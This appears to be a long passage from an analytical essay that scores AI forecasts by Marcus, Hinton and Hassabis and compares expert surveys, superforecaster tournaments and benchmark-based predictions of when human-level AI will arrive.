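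The table scores the main predictions of Marcus, Hinton and Hassabis by the same rule. A prediction whose original wording identifies an outcome is right or wrong if events have settled it, and unresolved if they haven't yet. A prediction is too vague if people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether it came true.

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
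| 2015 | Hinton | Computers could converse naturally and have common sense within a decade | Right about conversation; too vague about common sense |
| 2016 | Hinton | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Wrong |
| 2018 | Marcus | AGI will take more than deep learning | Unresolved |
| 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong |
| 2023 | Hinton | AI will surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years | Unresolved |
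| 2024 | Marcus | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027 | Unresolved |
| January 2025 | Marcus | AI will replace few if any radiologists in 2025 | Right |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | His company will have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year | Wrong |
| December 2025 | Hinton | AI will become able to replace many jobs in 2026 | Too vague |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | AGI is five to ten years away | Unresolved |
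| May 2026 | Hassabis | AGI will arrive in about 2030, plus or minus a year | Unresolved |
| 2026 | Marcus | AGI will not arrive this decade | Unresolved |

### Marcus's ten limits

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus traced many of the weaknesses of neural networks to a problem he had found in 1997. He had trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111), for example, they answered 14 (1110). All even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 there. Marcus concluded that networks *interpolate*, finding answers close to their training examples, but cannot *extrapolate* beyond them.

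He listed ten limits of deep learning. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of how each has fared.

| Limit in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs enormous amounts of data | Still true of training, but a trained model can use a new word after one definition |
| Learns superficially and fails when a task changes slightly | Much reduced, since the best models can learn unfamiliar games |
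| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as clauses within clauses | Largely overcome in language |
| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unstated | Largely overcome for everyday questions |
| Is not transparent | Still true, though researchers can interpret some of what happens inside |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Partly overcome, since models draw on what they learned from text |
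| Cannot inherently distinguish causes from correlations | Partly overcome |
| Presumes a stable world | Partly overcome, since models can look up news but seldom keep learning |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Still true |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Still true where a mistake would be costly |

Marcus worded nine of the ten with "thus far", so those nine were claims about the technology as of January 2018, and he had good evidence for most of them. In one experiment he cited, 16 programs answered questions about passages of text. When researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each passage, the programs' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

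He was less successful at predicting which weaknesses would last. He thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now answer such questions easily.

### The prompt tests

Marcus then tried questions like these on language models. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), he treated OpenAI's GPT-2 as a test in the old dispute over whether minds need innate knowledge. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or concept of an object. Marcus wrote that if such a system could really converse and reason, it would be a "vindication for Hinton's position". GPT-2 could not do so in his tests. When he described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark he devised. He concluded that it was time to consider investing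 in other approaches.

Later that year, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Ernest Davis (2020), a computer scientist at New York University, reported similar failures by its successor, GPT-3. Given a prompt in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be hard and had dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 handled sensibly, so the results showed that GPT-3 had these weaknesses but not how often they appeared.

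In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander ran a selection of both sets of prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that it got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, and 4.5 of the six GPT-3 prompts. Alexander marked the answers himself, and some of his marks were generous. But he also tried similar questions of his own, to check that OpenAI had not just taught the model Marcus's examples. He expected each new model to keep correcting the failures that critics had found in the last. He made a bet on this, about AI-generated pictures, with one of his readers rather than with Marcus, and declared himself the winner in 2025.

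Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that Alexander's argument was true but incomplete. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he granted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He thinks language models lack a proper internal model of the world. This could be true even if models learned to handle every example he chose. But an underlying defect should cause some failure that persists from one model to the next, and Marcus did not identify one with his prompts.

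### The wall

Marcus made his best-known claim in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). The article is more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that we were "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 the following March. The title was wrong about the pace of progress, and the sentence in the article is too hedged to be judged right or wrong. In Fortune (2025), Marcus wrote that he had always known the trend could not last.

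Marcus's narrower claim, that scaling alone would not produce genuine comprehension or trustworthy answers, has held up better. Models still make confident mistakes, and developers improved the models' reasoning with new kinds of training as well as greater size. However, the new methods are still deep learning, which Marcus expected to be "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He cited a 2021 contest in which a program based on symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. He inferred that deep learning often struggles with novelty, but GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

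In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus graded about 20 statements from the article. He judged most still true, a few open and none wrong. At least one grade was mistaken. He wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, but Waymo, Google's sister company, was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

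In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus was 90% sure that AI would need a fundamentally new approach and 80% sure that it would need to manipulate symbols, compared with Alexander's 60% and 34%. The second prediction is hard to score because Marcus counts so much as symbolic that almost any successful system might confirm it. In his 2024 self-assessment, he included a technique that lets language models look up documents. Models now also write and run computer programs, which manipulate symbols by definition.

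### Marcus's bets and yearly lists

In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 and proposed five tests to decide the winner, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk would have won if AI passed three of them, but he did not take the bet.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did agree to a bet in December 2024. He wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Several concern understanding films and novels or writing long programs without bugs. But as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out, Brundage cannot win unless AI produces at least one of a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay or a Nobel-quality discovery, because those are three of the ten tasks.

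The loser gives money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. If *p* is the chance that AI manages eight tasks, the stakes are fair when

*p* × 2,000 = (1 − *p*) × 20,000

which gives *p* = 20/22, or about 91%. Brundage should therefore have been at least 91% confident. Marcus needed to think only that AI had more than a 9% chance of falling short, so his side of the bet is consistent with a much weaker scepticism than he usually expresses.

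Marcus also publishes predictions each year. For 2025 he predicted no AGI and few if any radiologists replaced. Both predictions came true, at least by his demanding definition of AGI. But someone who predicts each year that AGI will not arrive that year will be right until it does, so a run of correct predictions tells us little about when it will arrive. For 2026 he predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble, though he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. He set no date for the fall, so the prediction is too vague to score. His forecast that GPT-5 would disappoint is also too vague. R&D World reports a considerable backlash at its launch, but users' reactions don't measure what a model can do.

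### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. By 2021 programs had equalled or beaten radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as finding cancer in mammograms. But radiologists also weigh a patient's history, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and no program could do the whole job. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, reported in 2023, radiologists who used AI found about a fifth more cancers and did 44% less reading of scans. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025.

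Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Hospitals that followed his advice would now be short of doctors. In the formula (*N* − *m*) / *r*, he had also made *N* too small, because he treated a job that requires many abilities as if it required one.

Hinton did better on language. In a 2015 *Guardian* interview, which Marcus quotes in The Gradient, he described a plausible path from the software of the time to programs with something like human reasoning, by representing thoughts as long lists of numbers. The *Guardian* reported that such programs could arrive within a decade. By 2025, language models that represent text as long lists of numbers could converse fluently and solve difficult problems. Whether they have common sense depends on what the phrase means, but by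 the standard Marcus set in 2020, they count heavily in Hinton's favour.

In 2017 Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the learning method he had helped to develop, because it depended on human-labelled examples. According to Marcus, Hinton thought that researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods. Developers avoided the labelling problem by training models to predict text, and they still use backpropagation. In 2020 Hinton said that deep learning would "be able to do everything", but that this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs. Marcus quoted the sentence in *Nautilus* but left out the part about breakthroughs.

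In May 2023 Hinton predicted, "without much confidence", that machines would become more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years. He had previously thought it would take 30 to 50 years or longer. He had spent decades trying to improve neural networks by making them more like the brain, but now suspected that they already learned better than the brain does.

- *Sharing.* Thousands of copies of a network can each learn something different and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy knows all of it. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language.
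- *Compactness.* Hinton put the largest language models at no more than a trillion connections, a hundredth of the brain's total, yet thought that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times as much as any one person.

The first advantage is real, and people have nothing like it. Whether the second is real depends on what is measured. A language model stores more knowledge per connection than a brain, but learns it from far more text than a child hears. Hinton's doubts in 2017 were about how much data networks need. His training in psychology was the same in 2023, but by then he had seen what the new models could do.

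At the end of December 2025, Hinton warned on CNN that AI would be able to replace many jobs in 2026. He also said that the length of task it could complete was doubling about every seven months, so within a few years it would manage software projects that take people months. The second claim will be possible to check, but the first is harder to check without knowing how many jobs count as "many" and who decides whether a machine can replace someone.

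### Hassabis in January and May

In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Marcus compared two of Hassabis's forecasts. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. In May he told an audience at Stanford that it was a few years away, in about 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus quoted him correctly. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* independently reports the first forecast, and the second is in the transcript from McDowell, where the software wrote the year as "20, 30".

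But Marcus left out a third statement, from the same week in Davos. A moderator reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he replied, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Fortune (2026) also reported the 50% estimate, with the proviso that models built exactly like today's would not be enough. An even chance by about 2030 is close to what he said in May. So most of the inconsistency Marcus found between January and May already existed in January, between two conversations a few days apart.

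Hassabis's forecast did become more precise. A 50% chance by the end of 2030 leaves the other 50% for later years or never, while "plus or minus a year" leaves very little for either. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that AI agents had become useful in people's work that year and that several technologies had come together sooner than he expected. In January he had said that current systems still lacked several things, including long-term planning and the ability to keep learning, which Kantrowitz (2026) quotes him as saying "has not been cracked yet". He did not tell the Stanford audience that anyone had since solved it.

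He may also have meant something different by AGI. In January he used the term for a system with every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart, and physical skill as well. At Stanford he described it only as the next, really general version of AI. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that at Google's developer conference that week he called AGI possible within five years, which is a weaker claim than expecting it by then.

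Marcus accepts the January definition and, using it, wrote that AGI is not even close and will not arrive this decade. He has also disputed, in *Nature*, that human-level AI is already here. His forecast is compatible with Hassabis's five to ten years but conflicts with the date of 2030, though both men could still turn out right if each kept to his own definition.

Few of Hassabis's predictions have come due. He has often said that he and his co-founders thought of DeepMind in 2010 as a 20-year project, so he has long kept to a date of 2030. In March 2025 he said human-level AI was five to ten years away. He gave the same range in January 2026, which made the predicted dates ten months later. In January 2025 he said he hoped Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. A year later the target was the end of 2026.

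Hassabis made a more revealing mistake in expecting, like Dreyfus, that understanding would need some contact with the world. He told the Stanford audience that the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well transformers learned language from the internet, without acting in the world through robots or simulations. He now suspects that the people who rate a model's answers supply a little of that contact. He also recalled that DeepMind's first program went for months without winning a point at Pong, a simple bat-and-ball video game, and that he wondered whether the company was 10 or 20 years too early. The program was winning whole games soon afterwards, which suggests that people who build such systems can be as wrong as their critics about what a current failure means.

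### What each of them stands to gain

Hassabis runs a laboratory that competes for money and staff, and an early date for AGI helps attract both. He himself complained in January that others were turning AGI into a marketing term, and suggested at Stanford that people might have ulterior motives, such as raising money, for some of their public messages about AI. Yet he gave his own most precise date in the same week as Google's main product event. The timing looks bad, but he also worked for Google in January, when he gave both the earlier and the later date.

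Hinton worked for Google when he made his forecast about radiologists and when he doubted backpropagation a year later. He left in May 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Since then he has warned against the technology that made him famous, which makes a commercial motive unlikely. But a warning gets more attention if the danger is close, so he too has a reason to prefer early dates.

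Marcus writes books and a newsletter for an audience that expects scepticism from him. When he published his tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3, he was also chief executive of Robust.AI, a robotics company that might have gained if investors had looked beyond deep learning. But he had been making the same argument since 1998, long before he had a company.

Companies also have influence because they decide who can examine their models. Marcus and Davis complained that OpenAI put off their requests for research access to GPT-3 while giving journalists access, so a colleague had to run their prompts and they could test only a few. Alexander, whose expectations were more favourable, thanked OpenAI for giving him access.

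Hinton shortened his timeline around the time he left Google, but he cited what the new models could do as his reason, and he left to speak freely about the dangers. Self-interest shows more clearly in how he and Marcus treat their mistakes. When Marcus reviewed his 2022 article, he conceded only that he would update the examples and slightly soften the title. Hinton narrowed his claim about radiologists after it failed.

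### Rival schools within one discipline

The dispute between Marcus and Hinton began inside cognitive science. In the 1980s psychologists were arguing about why children say "goed" instead of "went". Hinton's side, which favoured neural networks, thought a network could learn the pattern from examples without a rule. Marcus's doctoral research supported the other side, which held that children apply a rule such as "add *-ed*". Forty years later, Hinton expects networks to learn whatever intelligence requires, and Marcus expects them to need rules and symbols. To guess someone's forecast, it would help to know which school he belonged to, but not merely that he studied the mind.

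Three people are far too few to judge a discipline by, and these three are unusual members of theirs. All have founded AI companies, and all are famous partly for making bold claims. Their predictions are not a random sample either. Hinton's remark about radiologists is well known partly because Marcus keeps repeating it, just as admirers of deep learning keep repeating the title of Marcus's article. Neither side repeats the sensible, forgettable forecasts that psychologists and engineers made in 2016.

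## Surveys and forecasting tournaments: what each group predicted and how it scored

Surveys record forecasts from people who are not known for making them. In 1972, Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London. Most respondents thought that something like human-level AI would take 50 years or more, as Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee recount in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). This forecast was easy to get right because it had no upper limit, but the audience still did better than Simon, who had expected machines to be capable of any human work by 1980.

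The best-known early survey came 40 years later. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Responses | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
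| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 |

The overall median was 2040, largely because people who had chosen to attend a conference on AGI supplied 42% of the answers. Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, yet the people there gave a slightly earlier date than the most cited AI researchers did. Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Respondents chose cognitive science most often (48%), compared with 40% for neural networks and 37% for faster hardware. Most of the progress since then has come from neural networks and faster hardware.

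Gruetzemacher and his colleagues found the same effect of attendance in 2018, when they surveyed people at two large machine-learning and AI conferences and at a smaller one on human-level AI. People at the smaller conference gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. The median dates given by students, academics, engineers and executives did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The most likely explanation is that people who already expect human-level AI soon go to conferences about it.

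These researchers asked about the share of paid human tasks that machines could do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that they would be able to do 99% within 50 years.

None of the surveys discussed here sampled cognitive scientists as a separate group. A few probably answered at the philosophy conference, and the 2018 meeting on human-level AI included a conference on designs inspired by biological minds. But no survey has produced a median date from psychologists to compare with one from machine-learning researchers.

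### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. In 2016 it wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and by 2023 it had expanded to six leading venues. It asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could do every occupation. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

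| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves, so the dates are not the median of people's answers. If three people put the chance by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, even though two of them disagree sharply. The real answers were about that scattered. In 2016 some respondents were confident of success within a decade, while others saw only a 10% chance by the end of the century.

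Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task hardly changed. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, from AI Impacts, reports an expected wait of 37 years, down from 45 in 2016, which moved the date only from 2061 to 2059. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, describes a separate 2019 survey that asked a slightly easier question, about when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Machine-learning researchers gave this an even chance by 2060. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. The 49 whose answers could be matched had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could be chance in such a small group. Researchers did come to expect some narrower achievements much sooner. In 2016 they expected an AI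 to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 by 2034.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which machine-learning researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved 12 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The researchers had been working on this technology all along, and many had read the papers behind it, but most of the change in their collective forecast came after the public had also seen the products.

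The newest survey figures are already old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey, reports that about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, and this may make the median forecast later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people in company laboratories. More answers from company staff would add both inside knowledge and bias.

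### Every task and every occupation

In 2023 the predicted date by which machines would be able to do every task was 2047, and the date for every occupation was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to defend, since an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task a surgeon performs, including deciding what to do next, they can do the surgeon's job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

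Neither the wording of the questions nor differences between the respondents explain the gap. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* quotes both questions. Both are about machines that are better and cheaper than human workers, and both exclude jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so slow employers and cautious regulators should not affect the answers. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

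People asked about tasks probably imagined different things from people asked about occupations. "Task" suggests something short and well defined, such as translating a page. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated, so they had hard cases in mind before they gave a date. In the formula (*N* − *m*) / *r*, they seem to have assumed a larger *N* because of the words "every occupation", although both questions required machines to be able to do the same things.

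Another change of wording has a smaller effect. AI Impacts distinguishes a fixed-probabilities question ("In what year will the chance reach 50%?") from a fixed-years question ("What is the chance by 2043?"). Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both. Zhang and colleagues found that people given fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than those given fixed years. They also found that researchers with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with first degrees from North America, although neither the wording of a question nor where a person studied has any bearing on when machines will match people.

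These results suggest that most machine-learning researchers have no date in mind until someone asks them for one, so "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" claims more than the evidence supports. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions and giving a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

The changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant. The dates for tasks and occupations have both moved earlier since 2022. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved two years earlier while the date for occupations moved about 28 years later, so a change between two surveys can be mostly noise.

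### The 76% who doubted scaling

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The 76% figure is a judgement about method, so it cannot stand in for a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Someone can believe that scaling will fail and still expect AGI soon, if they think researchers will find something better. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report from Playtech, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought it required a fundamental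 breakthrough. These shares add up to about 118%, so at least 18% must have held both opinions. The sample is small, and Cybernews is not a research institute.

The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. By early 2025 companies were already training models to reason at length, which some respondents would have counted as scaling and others as a new idea.

### Twenty-five interviews across disciplines

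Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the surveys had asked too narrow a group. In her view, machine-learning experts are easy to identify, but it is harder to say whose training equips them to judge what intelligence is. She also thought a predicted date was of little use without the reasons behind it. In 2019 and early 2020 she interviewed 25 people about what deep learning could not do, and did not ask for dates.

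Eight of the 25 worked in machine learning and seven in other parts of computer science. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two computational neuroscientists, two mathematicians and an engineer. Cremer chose them for the range of their arguments, so her study cannot show how common any opinion is. She defined the target as algorithms that collectively perform like average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work, and admitted that no such tests existed.

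Her questions included whether recognising images shows that a network understands concepts, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. She fitted the questions to each person's field, so she did not ask philosophers about technical attacks on networks or machine-learning researchers about how children develop. This kept people within their expertise, as Ballantyne would advise, but it makes the disciplines' answers hard to compare.

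The interviews produced a list of 40 limitations, ranging from conscious perception to *adversarial attacks*, in which someone makes a network fail by altering its input very slightly. Cremer warned that some overlapped and might be the same problem under different names. Two of them were a poor ability to build and take apart sentences according to grammatical rules and weak reasoning about unfamiliar cases. Training larger models on more text reduced several such limitations at once, so the length of the list was no guide to how long they would take to overcome.

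Everyone agreed that deep learning was useful. The optimists were impressed by how much more data and computing power had achieved, and thought that trial and error might be enough without a theory. The pessimists thought that essential insights were missing, and often argued from what they knew of animal intelligence. One called the belief that progress would continue "a form of religion" and said that anyone who had studied cognition or language would see how much was missing. An optimist replied, in effect, that someone who puts the chance of success within ten years at 0.1% must be more than 99% sure that many reasonable views are wrong. Both sides believed that their own position accounted better for the uncertainty.

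Cremer found five "origins of disagreement", questions that both sides used to support opposite conclusions. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of how each stands now.

| Origin | What the experts disagreed about | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Whether networks form abstract representations effectively | Mostly settled for the optimists in language, though models sometimes solve visual puzzles with rules that no person would use |
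| Generalisation | Whether the way networks generalise is a reason for optimism | Moved towards the optimists, since models now learn unfamiliar games, but after far more training than a person gets |
| Causal models | Whether deep learning can build compact explanations of how the world works, and whether it needs to | Open: models explain familiar causes well and are less reliable at discovering new ones |
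| Planning | Whether long-term planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough | Moved towards the optimists for software, but planning came largely from language models and practice on checkable problems |
| Intervention | Whether a system must learn by acting in a complex, real environment | Open for physical work, but language needed much less action than many people expected |

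None of the five has moved decisively towards the pessimists. Their arguments look stronger on causes and action, which psychologists study in infants and animals, than on language, where linguists might have seemed to have the advantage. Cremer had warned against using her results to judge progress more than a few years ahead. She proposed that pessimists choose tasks that would change their minds if a machine could do them, and that optimists try to build machines that can. This is roughly what happened with ARC.

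### How to score a forecast

Surveys show what people expect, and a tournament shows who was right. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gives an event, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

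Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two people forecast three events, and the first two happen but the third does not.

| | Event 1 (happened) | Event 2 (happened) | Event 3 (did not) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 80% | 70% | 20% | (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.06 |
| Bold forecaster | 99% | 95% | 90% | (0.0001 + 0.0025 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.27 |

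The bold forecaster was closer on the first two events but scored worse than chance overall, because squaring the errors heavily penalizes a confident mistake.

### The contest on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Experienced forecasters, most of them not AI researchers, predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions that Steinhardt had helped to create. The best score on it at the time was 6.9%.

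The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure startlingly high and had expected less himself. At the end of June 2022, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%, close to the level forecast for three years later. The gain in the first year was 43.4 percentage points, more than seven times the 5.8 points the forecasters had predicted.

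Progress was also faster than expected on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, where the forecast was about 57% and the result was 67.5%. It was slower than expected on a test of whether networks could still recognise pictures slightly altered to deceive them, where the forecast was about 70% and the best system scored about 67%. The forecasters had underestimated progress in language models and overestimated progress on a weakness in machine vision that people do not share.

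Steinhardt knew far more about MATH than the forecasters he paid, but his expectations were further from the result than theirs. Knowing a benchmark well may make this mistake more likely, because someone who has worked through the problems knows how hard they are for people.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, compared specialists with superforecasters on a larger scale in a tournament on threats to humanity, held from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate and extinction risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams from their own group and then in mixed teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. After months of argument, the two groups were barely closer together on AI.

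In September 2025 the institute reported how accurate each group's forecasts had been on the questions whose outcomes were known by then. The table shows the probability each group had given to AI performing as well as it did.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Record score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Record score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Record score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
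| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The median superforecaster expected a gold-medal score at the Olympiad in 2035, ten years too late, and the median expert expected one in 2030, five years too late. If the forecasts are scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Lower scores are better, so the experts did better than the superforecasters, but both did worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

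Across all the tournament's subjects, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore reflect something about AI in those three years rather than expertise in general. Superforecasters tend to start from how often things have changed in the past, which works well for wars and elections but badly when a technology speeds up. Many of the experts also came from communities that worry about AI and expect it to advance quickly. About two-fifths of all the experts, compared with about a tenth of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated advanced AI as a danger. The experts may have been right about AI because they understood the technology or because they belonged to a community that expected fast progress, and four successes are too few to show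 which.

Machine-learning authors as a whole have less of a track record. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey they gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Coding agents were doing that kind of work well before then. This does not make the forecast wrong, since a 50% chance by 2028 allows for arrival in 2025. But if most capabilities arrive earlier than expected, the forecasters as a group probably underestimated the pace of progress.

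### The panel of 2026

The institute now questions the same people repeatedly, in a panel that compares experts with the public and also includes superforecasters. Its report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, again without mentioning cognitive scientists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that the panel made in April and May 2026 about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do unaided. METR times skilled people on software tasks to measure how long the tasks are, then finds the longest ones that a model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours.

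| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which eight-hour tasks become likely | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The three groups almost agree about 2026 and then diverge by up to nine years. The later dates look odd beside the short-term forecasts. The experts allowed a little over eight months for growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, which is log₂(3.4 / 1.5), or about 1.2 doublings, at a rate of one every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, so at the same pace machines would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts must have expected the trend to slow down soon after the end of 2026, and the public must have expected it almost to stop. They may turn out to be right, and medians from different questions need not fit together exactly, but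 the same assumption of a slowdown failed on MATH.

The superforecasters, who had been the more sceptical group in 2022, now expected eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, superforecasters gave a median probability of 8% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, compared with 20% among experts on AI forecasting.

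The panel set a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote such dates without that condition. Taking it into account, the experts gave roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, and an even chance only some years later.

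AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do *every* task, including physical ones, by 2042. Definitions matter, but they do not explain all the disagreement between groups, since this harder target has the earlier date.

The institute's question wording has also caused trouble. One question asked experts to estimate what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid." Their answer, 23%, was first reported as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if they expected that share of panelists to misjudge it. The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed out the error, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

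### From benchmark scores to a date

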